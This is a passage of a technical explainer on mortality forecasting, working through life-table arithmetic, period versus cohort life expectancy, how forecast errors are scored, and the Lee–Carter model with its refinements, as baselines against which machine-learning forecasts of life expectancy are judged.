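# Life tables and demographic models as the baseline for machine-learning forecasts of life expectancy

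## How period and cohort life tables are built

A life table shows death and survival by age. It applies the risk of dying at each age to an imaginary group of newborns until all have died, and gives their life expectancy, the average number of years they live. Governments use life tables to plan pensions, insurers use them to price annuities, and demographers (who study populations statistically) use them to compare mortality between countries and periods. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years, with 76.5 for men and 81.4 for women.

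A life table describes death rates that people have already experienced, so estimating life expectancy for 2050 requires forecasting the rates first. Demographers do this with models that extend the regular patterns of mortality by age and over time. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning models on the same records. These models learn patterns from the data instead of having them written in by hand. It is hard to judge how well they forecast from their errors alone, because an error of half a year may be excellent or poor depending on what a simpler method would have achieved with the same data. Life tables and demographic models provide that comparison, and both use the arithmetic below.

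### From a death rate to a life expectancy

Life tables are built from death rates. The death rate at age x, m_x, is the number of deaths at that age divided by the person-years lived at that age. One person alive for a whole year contributes one person-year, and two people alive for six months each contribute one between them. If 50 people aged 60 die in a year in which people of that age live 10,000 person-years, m_60 is 0.005.

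No country records person-years directly, so statisticians estimate them from population counts. *Methods Protocol for the Human Mortality Database* (Wilmoth, Andreev and colleagues, 2021) shows the possible error with a deliberately small example. One death over about 1.1 exactly measured person-years gives a death rate of 0.91. Averaging the population at the start and end of the year gives 1.5 person-years and a rate of 0.67. The approximation is generally reliable in a large population.

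A death rate is not yet a probability. Its denominator is time lived, and people who die during the year live only part of it. Let l_x people reach age x, let d_x of them die before their next birthday, and let a_x be the average share of the year lived by those who die in it. Survivors contribute a full year each, so the person-years come to L_x = l_x − (1 − a_x) d_x. The death rate is d_x / L_x, the probability of dying q_x is d_x / l_x, and a little rearranging connects them:

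q_x = m_x / (1 + (1 − a_x) m_x)

At most ages deaths fall fairly evenly through the year, so a_x is one half. The difference between a death rate and a probability of death then matters mainly where mortality is high. A rate of 0.005 becomes a probability of 0.00499, while a rate of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.4.

Everything else in the table follows from q_x. The table-maker picks a starting number of births, l_0, usually 100,000, and computes:

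- survivors to the next birthday: l_(x+1) = l_x × (1 − q_x)
- deaths at each age: d_x = l_x × q_x
- person-years lived at each age: L_x = l_x − (1 − a_x) d_x
- person-years lived at age x and all later ages: T_x = L_x + L_(x+1) + … to the end of the table
- remaining life expectancy: e_x = T_x / l_x

Here is a complete life table for an imaginary species, with 4,000 births and no survivors to a fourth birthday. Deaths in the first year of life come early in that year, so a_0 is 0.2.

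| Age x | m_x | a_x | q_x | l_x | d_x | L_x | T_x | e_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3125 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 6,950 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,750 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,125 | 1,350 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 450 | 450 | 225 | 225 | 0.50 |

In the top row, q_0 = 0.3125 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.3125) = 0.25, so 1,000 of the 4,000 people die and 3,000 survive to begin the second row. The 1,000 who died lived a fifth of a year each, so the row's total is 3,000 + 200 = 3,200 person-years. Once L_x is filled in for every age, summing that column from the bottom upward gives T_x. Life expectancy at birth (e0) is then 6,950 / 4,000 = 1.74 years. The death rates in the last two rows are above 1, which is possible for a rate, though not for a probability, when people die quickly.

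Life expectancy at birth (e0) is also the mean age at death in the table. A thousand deaths occur at an average age of 0.2, 1,200 at 1.5, 1,350 at 2.5 and 450 at 3.5. Multiplying each number of deaths by its average age and adding the results again gives 6,950 years, and dividing by the 4,000 deaths gives the same e0.

The same steps reproduce the rows of a real table. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives US mortality in 2023, as used in the 2026 Trustees Report on the finances of the US public pension system. It lists q_x, l_x and e_x for each sex. Of 100,000 men, 79,084 reach age 65, and their probability of dying within the year is 0.016455. That implies 1,301 deaths and 77,783 survivors to age 66, which matches the next row. Between the two birthdays, the men live (79,084 + 77,783) / 2 = 78,433.5 person-years. The survivors live another 17.41 years each on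 average, or about 1,354,202 person-years. Dividing the sum by 79,084 gives a life expectancy of 18.12 years at age 65, which matches the published figure.

The same calculation also reproduces the printed values at age 100. With 2,758 women alive at 100 and a 0.329680 probability of dying before 101, it gives 1,849 survivors at 101 and a remaining life expectancy of 2.23 years.

Remaining life expectancy falls more slowly than age rises, because survivors have already lived through the risks of earlier ages. In the 2024 table of Arias and colleagues, a 65-year-old lives another 19.7 years on average, to age 84.7, compared with 79.0 for a newborn.

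### The first year of life and the last ages

Infancy is one of two parts of the table that need their own methods. Most infants who die do so soon after birth, so assuming that deaths are spread evenly over the year is badly wrong. Wilmoth and colleagues use the infant death rate and formulas fitted to observed data to estimate a_0, the average time lived by infants who die before their first birthday. For boys, the formula gives 0.14 of a year (about 50 days) at 6 deaths per 1,000 person-years, and 0.30 of a year (about 109 days) at rates above 83 per 1,000.

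Arias and colleagues calculate q_0 from infant deaths and births instead of converting it from m_0. Of the infants who died in the United States in 2024, 17,564 were born that year and 2,486 the year before. Dividing each number by the births in the same birth year (3,628,934 in 2024 and 3,596,017 in 2023) and adding the results gives q_0 = 0.005531, which matches the value in their table.

The choice of a_0, the average fraction of a year lived by infants who die before their first birthday, has very little effect on life expectancy in the United States today. Using 0.5 instead of 0.13 to compute the person-years of boys in the 2023 table changes their e0 by less than a day. The choice matters more when infant mortality is high, as it is in some of the data forecasters use when they fit models to a century or more of history. With an infant death rate of 0.15 for boys, lowering a_0 from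 0.5 to 0.3 lowers q_0 from 0.140 to 0.136, or about 380 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. If survivors have 55 years ahead of them, this raises e0 by almost a fifth of a year.

Death rates are hard to measure at the oldest ages. Few people are still alive, so the observed rates fluctuate by chance, and records often overstate age. US statisticians therefore use data from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, which requires proof of age at enrollment. Arias and colleagues blend Medicare death rates with ordinary registration data from age 66 to 94 and use Medicare alone from 95 to 99. They then fit a logistic curve, proposed by the demographer Väinö Kannisto, from about age 85 and extend it to 120. On this curve, the death rate rises steeply at first, then ever more slowly toward a ceiling of 1.

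Everyone eventually dies, so the last row of the table has a probability of dying of 1. Demographers call this closing the table. Arias and colleagues close theirs at "100 and older", where 2,116 survivors live a total of 4,709 person-years, taken from the extended curve, or an average of 2.2 years each. Wilmoth and colleagues close theirs at 110 and assume a constant death rate above that age. Average remaining life is then one divided by the rate, so a death rate of 0.8 would mean 1.25 years.

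*Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100*, by the Social Security actuaries Bell and Miller, raises the probability of dying by a fixed percentage per year of age, 5 percent for men and 6 percent for women, phased in from age 95, instead of using a curve. Women's mortality would eventually exceed men's under this rule, so from that age the two are set equal. Bell and Miller described the rule for the 2005 Trustees Report, and it still determines the values at the oldest ages in the 2023 table. In that table, a woman's probability of dying at 108 is 0.537185. A 6 percent rise would make it 0.569416 at 109, above the male value of 0.568854, so the table uses 0.568854 for both sexes.

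These methods give different results at extreme old ages. With the parameters that Arias and colleagues publish for 2024, the logistic curve implies a probability of dying of about 0.53 at age 110 and 0.62 at 119, compared with 0.60 and 0.93 in the Social Security table. The difference hardly affects life expectancy at birth, since only 2 men and 7 women in 100,000 reach 110. But it matters a great deal in research on the limits of human life, because the values at those ages mostly reflect the choice of curve rather than observed deaths.

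### Period tables and cohort tables

All the real tables so far are period tables. A period life table applies the death rates of one year, or a short run of years, to an imaginary group from birth to death. Its rows come from different generations. In a 2023 table, the death rate at age 80 comes from people born around 1943, and the rate at age 20 comes from people born around 2003. A cohort life table follows people born in the same year through the death rates they actually experience as they age. Both kinds of table use the same columns and formulas and differ only in where the death rates come from.

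When death rates fall over time, period and cohort tables give different life expectancies. An example with three age groups (0 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 and over) and mortality that improves over three successive 30-year periods shows why. The last column uses the rule for an open age group, so death rates of 0.08, 0.0625 and 0.05 give 12.5, 16 and 20 years of remaining life.

| Period | Chance of dying before 30 | Chance of dying between 30 and 60 | Average years lived after 60 |
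|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 16 |
| Third | 5% | 10% | 20 |

This example starts with 1,000 births at the start of the first period and assumes that deaths before age 60 occur, on average, midway through each age group. The period table applies the first period's mortality, shown in the top row, at every age. Of the 1,000 people, 800 survive to age 30 and 600 to age 60. The group lives 27,000 person-years before age 30, 21,000 between 30 and 60, and 7,500 after 60. Dividing the total of 55,500 by the 1,000 births gives a life expectancy at birth of 55.5 years.

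The real cohort moves diagonally down the table. Its members face the first period's risks as children, so 800 again reach 30. By then the second period has begun, so only 20 percent of them die before 60, and 640 survive. Those 640 live an average of 20 more years under the third period's rates, assuming those rates hold until they have all died. The cohort lives 27,000, 21,600 and 12,800 person-years in the three age groups, which gives a cohort life expectancy of 61.4 years. This is almost six years more than the period figure for the time of their birth, but 12 years less than the 73.4 in the third period's table, because these people lived through the first period's higher childhood mortality.

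Actual generations show the same gap. US period life expectancy in 1900 was 46.4 years for men and 49.0 for women. Bell and Miller estimate that men born that year lived 51.5 years on average and women 58.3. Their data ran to 2001, when almost all of that cohort had died, so these estimates depend very little on forecasts. For babies born in 2023, Bye, Morgan and Morris (2026), in *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65*, give a period figure of 78.4 years and a cohort figure of 84.1, but nearly all of the death rates behind the cohort figure are projections.

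The figure of 78.4 years would be an accurate forecast for children born in 2023 only if death rates at each age stayed at their 2023 levels throughout the children's lives. A girl born in 2023 will turn 80 in 2103, but the period table assigns her the death rate of women who were 80 in 2023. If mortality keeps falling, she will probably live longer than the table implies; if it rises, period life expectancy will prove too high. Heuveline (2023), in *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks*, points out that it is odd to track changes in mortality with a number that is commonly understood to assume mortality does not change. This is most noticeable in a single year of unusually high mortality, when period life expectancy drops as though the high death rates would last for life.

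Period life expectancy summarizes current mortality well. It depends only on death rates, not on the age make-up of the population. A country with many retirees records many deaths per head even if its people are healthy at every age, but its life expectancy is still high. Heuveline also describes a second way to interpret the number, which involves no prediction about newborns. If a population had constant births, no migration and the present death rates forever, its size and age structure would settle down, and the average age at death would equal period life expectancy (e0). On this reading, e0 is the average age at death with the effects of past births and migration removed.

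Forecasters can predict either period or cohort life expectancy, but a forecast of one is not comparable with a forecast of the other. Most tests use period life expectancy because the outcome is known much sooner. Period life expectancy for 2024 was available by 2026, whereas the life expectancy of the cohort born in 2024 will not be known until the next century.

### The Human Mortality Database

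Nearly all of these tests use the Human Mortality Database, a joint project of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, the University of California, Berkeley, and the French demographic institute INED. It holds death rates and life tables for about 40 countries and areas, along with the births, deaths and population counts used to compute them. Its staff use the same method throughout, so differences between countries do not come from differences in calculation.

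The uniformity of the Human Mortality Database limits its coverage. According to its *Overview*, the database includes only populations with virtually complete death registration and censuses, so most of them are wealthy and industrialized. A method that forecasts well across the whole database works for countries such as Sweden, Japan and the United States, but its performance in countries with patchy records is still unknown.

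The series are also short for machine learning. The US has 92 annual tables, beginning in 1933 and running through 2024, according to the Human Mortality Database's *What's New?* page. South Korea's begin in 2003. Each table covers more than a hundred ages for each sex, but death rates at neighboring ages move closely together, so a table contains much less independent information than its number of cells would imply.

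At high ages, Wilmoth and colleagues replace the observed death rates in period tables with a fitted logistic curve. The curve starts at the first age from 80 upward with no more than 100 deaths in either sex, and at 95 at the latest. A researcher who tests a forecast against the life-table values for 97-year-olds is therefore partly testing whether it agrees with that curve. The database staff also do not correct for misreported ages, and they advise caution with old-age mortality, particularly in historical data.

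Data revisions cause a subtler problem. In 2020 the project revised Japanese births and deaths as far back as 2001 to add late registrations. Researchers who test a method by forecasting from 2010 with the current file are therefore using better data than anyone had in 2010. The effect is probably small for countries like these, but it gives every method tested this way an advantage over forecasts published at the time.

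### How to score a forecast

A forecast's jump-off year is the last year of data before the forecast begins, and its horizon is the number of years from the jump-off year to the year being forecast. Bell and Miller used data that end in 2001 to project that women's life expectancy would exceed men's by 4.2 years in 2025, a horizon of 24 years. Bye and colleagues now estimate the gap at 4.7 years from provisional data, so the error, forecast minus outcome, is −0.5 years.

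Judging the actuaries' forecast requires a baseline, the simpler or established forecast that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. The simplest baseline assumes no change. The gap in life expectancy between the sexes was 5.4 years in 2001, and a forecast of no change would have missed by +0.7 years, so the actuaries did somewhat better.

A small backtest, which hides the later years of a series and then forecasts them, shows how the other measures work. In the series of Bye and colleagues, US life expectancy for both sexes together was 77.3 years in 2005 and 78.5 in 2015. With 2015 as the jump-off year, one method predicts no change, and another continues the previous decade's average gain of 0.12 years per year.

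| Year | Outcome | No change | Error | Trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 78.62 | +0.12 |
| 2017 | 78.4 | 78.5 | +0.1 | 78.74 | +0.34 |
| 2018 | 78.6 | 78.5 | −0.1 | 78.86 | +0.26 |
| 2019 | 78.7 | 78.5 | −0.2 | 78.98 | +0.28 |

Bias is the average of the signed errors, and it shows whether a method's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Here the trend forecast has a bias of +0.25 year and the no-change forecast has a bias of −0.05 year. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. It is 0.25 year for the trend forecast and 0.10 year for the no-change forecast. A method can have zero bias and still make large errors, because positive and negative errors cancel. For example, errors of +2 and −2 years give a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of 2 years.

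On these four years, when American life expectancy stalled, the trend forecasts less accurately than an assumption of no change. The order reverses when the jump-off year is 2005 and the forecast is for 2015. Assuming no change then gives a figure 1.2 years too low, while extending the preceding decade's trend of 0.16 year annually gives one only 0.4 year too high. Because one country and a handful of years can favor almost any method, a serious comparison needs many countries, several jump-off years and a separate result for each horizon.

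Life expectancy at birth (e0) combines death rates at all ages into one number, so a model that predicts too many deaths among the young and too few among the old can still give a nearly correct e0. Scoring the predicted death rates at each age would reveal these errors.

Many forecasts come with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If a forecaster publishes 200 intervals at the 95 percent level, about 10 should miss the outcome. If 50 miss, coverage is only 75 percent and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage needs to be read alongside width, because an interval of 40 to 120 years for life expectancy will always contain the outcome but is too wide to be useful.

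## The Lee–Carter model and its variants

A forecast of life expectancy needs a death rate for every age in every future year. Projecting each age separately can produce patterns that no real population shows, such as 60-year-olds dying at a higher rate than 70-year-olds. In 1992 the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published a model that ties the death rates at all ages to one number per year, so the forecaster has to project only that number. Researchers often use the model as the benchmark for newer methods (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011, *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*).

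The model is one equation:

ln m_(x,t) = a_x + b_x k_t + error_(x,t)

Here m_(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a_x is the average of its logarithm over the years of data. The time index k_t gives the level of mortality in year t. The multiplier b_x measures how much the log death rate at age x responds to a change in the index, and the error is the remainder for that age and year. Logarithms suit the problem because death rates tend to fall by a steady percentage, which appears as a straight line on a log scale. Using logarithms also keeps every forecast rate above zero.

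### Fitting the model

An imaginary population with three ages and three years of data shows what the parts do.

| Age | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | a_x | b_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0330 | 0.0200 | 0.0121 | −3.91 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.00675 | 0.00500 | 0.00370 | −5.30 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 0.1221 | 0.1000 | 0.0819 | −2.30 | 0.2 |

Taking logarithms of the death rates and subtracting each age's average leaves deviations of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 at age 0; +0.3, 0 and −0.3 at age 40; and +0.2, 0 and −0.2 at age 80. Each age's deviations are the same series, k_t = 1, 0, −1, multiplied by a number specific to that age, b_x.

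Different values of a_x, b_x and k_t can give the same fitted death rates. For example, the rates stay the same if k_t is doubled and b_x is halved, or if a constant is added to k_t and a_x is adjusted to compensate. Lee and Carter therefore required the b_x to sum to 1 over all ages and the k_t to sum to 0 over all years. The scale of k_t is still arbitrary, so comparing a fall of 1.5 a year in one fit with a fall of 0.4 in another does not show which population improved faster.

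Real deviations never fit this pattern exactly, so Lee and Carter used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the one series and set of multipliers whose products come closest to the whole table of deviations, measured by squared error. The same calculation gives further pairs, each fitted to what the earlier ones missed, but Lee and Carter kept only the first. Booth, Maindonald and Smith (2002) report in *Age-Time Interactions in Mortality Projection* that this first pair typically accounts for about 95 percent of the variance in low-mortality populations. Much of that variance comes from the long decline that all ages share, so the figure does not show that the model gets the details right.

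Because the Lee–Carter model is fitted to the logarithms of death rates, a 10 percent error at age 10 counts as much as a 10 percent error at age 80, although far more people die at 80. Lee and Carter therefore adjusted each year's k_t after the first fit, keeping a_x and b_x fixed, so that the model reproduced the total number of deaths in that year.

Suppose the imaginary population has 1,000 infants, 10,000 people aged 40 and 2,000 aged 80 in year 3. With k_t at −1, the model gives 213 deaths: 12 among the infants, 37 at age 40 and 164 at age 80. If 220 people actually died, raising k_t to −0.86 matches that total, with 13, 39 and 168 deaths. Most of the extra deaths come at age 80, so the refitted index depends most on the ages at which most people die.

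### Projecting the index

Lee and Carter projected k_t as a random walk with drift:

k_t = k_(t−1) + d + e_t

Each year's index is last year's index plus a constant step d, the drift, plus a random shock e_t. The drift is negative when mortality is falling. Lee and Carter added a separate term for the influenza epidemic of 1918 to keep that year from distorting the fit. Lee (2015) recalls in *The Lee-Carter Model*, the slides for a talk, that he and Carter were surprised that such a simple process fitted the US index, and more surprised that it fitted other countries too. Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), in *Thirty years on*, still describe the index as "almost invariably linear".

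At an age where b_x = 0.02, an index that falls by 1.5 a year lowers the log death rate by 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 a year, or 0.6 over 20 years. Since e^(−0.6) = 0.549, the death rate after 20 years is 55 percent of its starting value. Repeating this calculation at every age and entering the resulting rates in a life table gives the forecast of e0.

The drift estimate is the average yearly change in k_t. Because the intermediate values cancel, this equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. An unusual final year therefore distorts both the forecast's starting point and its slope. If a severe winter leaves the last k_t 3 points too high after 30 yearly changes, the forecast starts 3 points too high and falls 0.1 points a year too slowly. After 20 years the index is 5 points too high, and at an age where b_x = 0.02, the forecast death rate is about 10 percent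 too high.

The forecast at each age is therefore a straight line on the log scale, extending the line that joins the fitted rates in the first and last years. This is close to a much simpler method, in which each age has its own random walk with drift. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, show that the Lee–Carter model is a special case of that method. They also prove that both methods eventually forecast an unrealistic age pattern. The single index delays this problem but does not remove it, because ages with different b_x still drift apart. For example, two neighboring ages might start with equal death rates but have b_x of 0.020 and 0.018. If the index falls by 1.5 a year, the second rate will be 35 percent higher than the first after a century.

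### How the prediction interval widens

A forecast h years ahead can miss because of the random shocks still to come, and because the estimated drift is slightly wrong. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, h of them add up to a variance of hσ². The drift is an average of n past yearly changes, so its own variance is σ²/n, and an error in it accumulates every year. Together:

variance of the k_t forecast = hσ² + h²σ²/n

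The first part makes the interval grow with the square root of the horizon. The second part grows in proportion to the horizon, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two. The next table continues the example above (b_x = 0.02, drift = −1.5), with assumed values of σ = 2 and n = 50.

| Horizon (years) | Standard deviation of k_t, shocks only | With drift uncertainty | Death rate, % of start | 95% interval |
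|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 97 | 90 to 105 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 74 | 56 to 97 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 55 | 36 to 83 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 22 | 10 to 49 |

When the model is fitted to 50 years of data, uncertainty about the drift adds little to the variance of a forecast one year ahead. At 50 years ahead it adds as much variance as the random shocks do, because the two contributions are equal when the horizon equals the length of the data.

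If every b_x is positive, a lower k_t always means a higher e0. Forecasters can therefore get an interval for life expectancy by calculating a life table at each end of the k_t interval. Booth, Maindonald and Smith did this for Australia, where life expectancy was 79.6 years in 1999. Their forecast for 2050 was 92.0 years, with a 95 percent interval from 85.1 to 99.8. The interval extends further above the forecast than below it because the relationship between e0 and k_t is nonlinear.

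Some users need more than an interval for each year. A pension fund's balance in 2050 depends on mortality in every year up to then, and a run of years with fewer deaths than expected costs more than if those years were scattered. Lee advises simulating perhaps a thousand random paths of k_t, calculating the fund's balance along each, and examining the spread of the results.

The formula for these intervals treats a_x and b_x as known and ignores the error term at each age, which makes the interval for a single death rate too narrow. Shang and colleagues compared ten methods of this family and found that all of them understated the variability of death rates. However, the single index tends to make the interval for life expectancy too wide, because it makes the forecast errors at all ages move together. If 40-year-olds do better than forecast, so do 80-year-olds, so their errors can't cancel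 in e0. The formula also leaves out the chance that the trend itself will break. Lee acknowledges this, calling the intervals an extrapolation of "business as usual".

### Assumptions that can fail

The forecast relies on b_x staying constant, k_t following a linear trend, and the model's fitted death rates being a sound starting point. Mortality trends in the twentieth century cast doubt on all three assumptions. Deaths from infectious disease fell first, mostly among the young. Deaths from chronic disease, which occur mainly among older people, rose and then began to decline around 1970. Booth, Maindonald and Smith describe how these trends offset each other in Australia and held mortality almost constant through the 1960s. A single linear trend and a single set of b_x values cannot describe the whole period.

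The best-known variants keep all or most of the equation but change how the forecaster uses the data. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues (2006) describe how these variants differ in *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*.

| Method | Years of data | k_t refitted to | Starting death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | All available | Total deaths | Fitted |
| Lee–Miller | From 1950 | Life expectancy at birth | Observed |
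| Booth–Maindonald–Smith | Chosen so that k_t is nearly straight | Deaths at each age | Fitted |
| Hyndman–Ullah | All available or from 1950 | Not refitted | Fitted |

### The jump-off error

The Lee–Carter forecast starts from the model's fitted death rates for the jump-off year, which differ from the observed rates. Refitting k_t corrects the total number of deaths, but the model can still assign too many to one age and too few to another. Life expectancy depends on the ages at which people die, since a death at 20 removes far more years of life than a death at 80.

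In *Evaluating the Performance of the Lee-Carter Method for Forecasting Mortality*, Lee and Miller (2001) examined a forecast for 1990 to 1997 based on US data for 1900 to 1989. They found that the mismatch in 1989 alone was 0.6 years of life expectancy for the two sexes combined. US life expectancy rose by about 0.16 years annually in the decade to 2005, so the forecast started with an error equal to nearly four years of gains at that rate.

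Their remedy is simple. They set a_x to the observed log death rates of the jump-off year and shift k_t so that it equals zero in that year. The model then supplies only the changes:

ln m_(x,T+h) = ln m_(x,T) + b_x (k_(T+h) − k_T)

where T is the jump-off year. The forecast now begins exactly where the data end.

An error at the start of a forecast matters most over short horizons. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues point out that this error shrinks as mortality falls, while an error in the trend keeps growing. The starting error shrinks because e0 responds less to the same percentage error in death rates when mortality is lower. It can shrink slowly, though. According to Lee, the 1992 US forecast began half a year off and was still half a year off 25 years later.

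When a forecast starts from observed death rates, any unusual rate in the jump-off year carries into the whole forecast. If the death rate at age 35 happens to be 5 percent high that year, every later forecast for that age is also 5 percent high. Some forecasters average the last two or three years instead, which seems a sensible compromise for small populations, where chance alone moves the rate at a single age by more than 5 percent.

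### Choosing the years to fit

Lee and Miller also dropped the data before 1950, because mortality fell fastest at different ages in the two halves of the century. Starting later gives b_x values closer to the recent pattern. But the 1950 start date is only a convention, and it suits Australian data poorly.

Booth, Maindonald and Smith used the data to choose the starting year. For each candidate year, they fitted the model up to 1999 and measured its error in reproducing the deaths at each age. They then replaced k_t with a straight line, measured the error again, and divided the second error by the first. A ratio near 1 means that the straight line fits almost as well. For Australia, the ratio rose when the starting year was earlier than 1968, so they fitted the model to 1968–99. The period 1950–99 was among the least satisfactory because it includes the 1960s, when k_t was flat.

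The b_x were also much steadier within 1968–99 than over the whole century. The procedure does not guarantee this, since it tests only whether k_t is linear. Booth, Maindonald and Smith expect a linear k_t and steady b_x to occur together in developed countries, whose mortality went through similar changes.

A short fitting period makes the drift less certain. The Australian data from 1907 to 1999 contain 92 yearly changes, and those from 1968 to 1999 contain only 31. With the same σ, the variance formula gives an interval for k_t that is about 30 percent wider for the shorter period at a 50-year horizon. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues applied the method to ten countries with data ending in 1985. The chosen starting years ran from 1962 to 1976, so the shortest series used ten years of data for a 15-year forecast.

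A more basic problem is also that the method selects a period because the index is straight over it, then calculates the interval as if the index had always been straight. The interval therefore does not account for the bends in the excluded years, which are evidence that the trend can change.

### Smoothing and more components

In the original model, every age follows the same index. Mortality can't then improve faster among the old in one decade and faster among the young in the next. Hyndman and Ullah (2005), in *Robust forecasting of mortality and fertility rates*, proposed a more flexible version. They first draw a smooth curve through each year's log death rates, which removes much of the chance variation between neighboring ages. They then describe the movement of the curves with several indices instead of one:

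ln m_(x,t) = a_x + b_(x,1) k_(t,1) + b_(x,2) k_(t,2) + … + error_(x,t)

The second set of multipliers can be positive at some ages and negative at others, so it can represent a period when the death rates of young adults rose while those of older people fell. When Booth, Maindonald and Smith fitted one index to Australian data for 1968–99, the remaining errors lay in diagonal bands across ages and years, which suggests that certain generations had unusually high or low mortality throughout. Adding a second index removed most of this pattern.

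The second index is harder to forecast than the first, which usually declines in a fairly straight line. The Australian second index had no steady trend, and Booth, Maindonald and Smith left it out of their forecasts. Hyndman and Ullah's approach allows a wider choice of time-series models. In their 2006 comparison, Booth, Hyndman and colleagues used six components and forecast each with a method that gives more weight to recent values and gradually flattens the trend. The extra flexibility improves the fit to past death rates, but they found that it did not make life expectancy forecasts significantly more accurate.

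Later versions also change how much each year counts. A robust version gives zero weight to years that the components fit unusually badly, such as years of war or epidemic. A weighted version reduces the weight of data by a fixed proportion for each year back. At 5 percent a year, data from 20 years ago count 36 percent as much as the latest. This avoids a sharp cutoff like 1950, but the forecaster still has to choose or estimate the rate of decay.

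### Keeping related populations together

Separate forecasts for similar populations tend to diverge. Suppose men and women have the same death rate at some age and the same b_x of 0.02, but the index falls by 1.5 a year for women and 1.2 for men. After 50 years the male rate is 35 percent higher than the female rate. A small difference in past trends, perhaps due to smoking, therefore produces a relative gap that keeps widening for as long as the forecast runs.

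In 2005 Nan Li and Ronald Lee proposed a method that demographers call coherent, meaning that related populations do not diverge without limit. The forecaster chooses a group of populations, pools their data and fits one Lee–Carter model to the whole group. This gives a common set of multipliers B_x and a common index K_t. Each population i keeps its own average pattern a_(i,x), and a second fit describes how it has departed from the group:

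ln m_(i,x,t) = a_(i,x) + B_x K_t + b_(i,x) k_(i,t) + error_(i,x,t)

The common index is still a random walk with drift. The population's own index k_(i,t) tends to return to a stable level. Its departure from that level each year is a fixed fraction of the previous year's departure, plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0.9 and a country is now 5 points from its stable level, the expected departure is 1.7 points after ten years and close to zero after fifty. Countries can differ in the short run, but in the long run their death rates at each age fall in a constant ratio to one another. In Lee's Swedish example, the gap between men and women widens when he forecasts the sexes separately and narrows in the coherent forecast.

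The forecast depends heavily on the choice of group. Lee tried the method on six populations in Eastern Europe, using the common trend of 15 low-mortality countries. Diagnostic checks eliminated Bulgaria, Hungary and Russia, leaving the Czech Republic, East Germany and Lithuania. For these three, joining the group turned a forecast decline in life expectancy into an increase and made the forecast much more uncertain. The increase came from the judgment that these countries would come to resemble Western Europe and Japan, although their own recent data suggested a decline.

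### Rotating the age pattern

Over a century, even small faults in b_x can produce implausible age patterns. Infant mortality has fallen faster than mortality at other ages, and a fixed b_x projects this to continue indefinitely. Li, Lee and Gerland (2013), in *Extending the Lee-Carter Method to Model the Rotation of Age Patterns*, faced this problem at the United Nations, which needed projections to 2100 for 196 countries and areas. They ran the standard method for 20 populations with very high life expectancy. Around 2008, the infant death rate was typically about 11 times the rate for 15- to 19-year-olds. By 2098, the projected infant rate was lower than the teenage rate in five populations, including Spain and Finland, and less than twice as high in seven more.

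No population on record has had lower mortality in infancy than in adolescence, and Li and colleagues argue on evolutionary grounds that none will. Their argument is suggestive at best, because humans evolved without modern medical care. A stronger reason to doubt that b_x stays fixed is that, in low-mortality countries, the decline in mortality has already slowed at young ages and sped up at old ages. Demographers call this change a rotation of b_x.

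Li and colleagues found the rotation too faint and too inconsistent between countries to estimate age by age, so they imposed a simple version of it. b_x keeps its original values until life expectancy reaches 80, then moves gradually toward a final pattern, which it reaches at a life expectancy of 102. In the final pattern, b_x is the same at every age below 65 and declines at higher ages. They chose 102 because it brings the average ratio of infant to teenage death rates to 7.8 in 2098, close to the 7.7 at which a simple model of past ratios settles. The rotation begins immediately for Japan, where life expectancy is already 82.7 years. For the United States, it begins around 2028 and makes almost no difference by 2048.

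The rotation changes how deaths are distributed across ages but does not change forecasts of life expectancy (e0). Li and colleagues first project e0 with the ordinary model, then adjust the index so that the rotated pattern gives the same e0. Scores based on e0 therefore cannot show whether the rotation is an improvement, though the rotation matters for forecasting the number of children or very old people.

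Liu and Shi (2023), in *Extensions of the Lee–Carter model to project the data‐driven rotation*, note that the Li–Lee method keeps mortality forecasts for different countries from diverging but, like almost all the other extensions, still lets forecasts for different ages diverge. Preventing both requires combining extensions. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015) describes a method that combines coherent forecasts for men and women, a correction for the jump-off error and a rotating age pattern.

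## Official projections and unfinished cohorts

The best-known official forecasts rely on more than the Lee–Carter model. Demographers at the United Nations, actuaries at the US Social Security Administration and users of Britain's standard actuarial model all have to choose a long-run pace of decline in death rates, and they choose it in different ways. Small differences in that pace add up. Death rates are 30 percent lower after 50 years if they fall by 0.7 percent a year, and 39 percent lower if they fall by 1 percent a year.

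### The United Nations method

The UN Population Division projects mortality to 2100 for 237 countries and areas. Most lack the long series of reliable death rates that the Lee–Carter model needs, so the staff project life expectancy first and then derive death rates from it. The latest edition, *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024), projects female life expectancy first, using a model that the statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues published in 2013.

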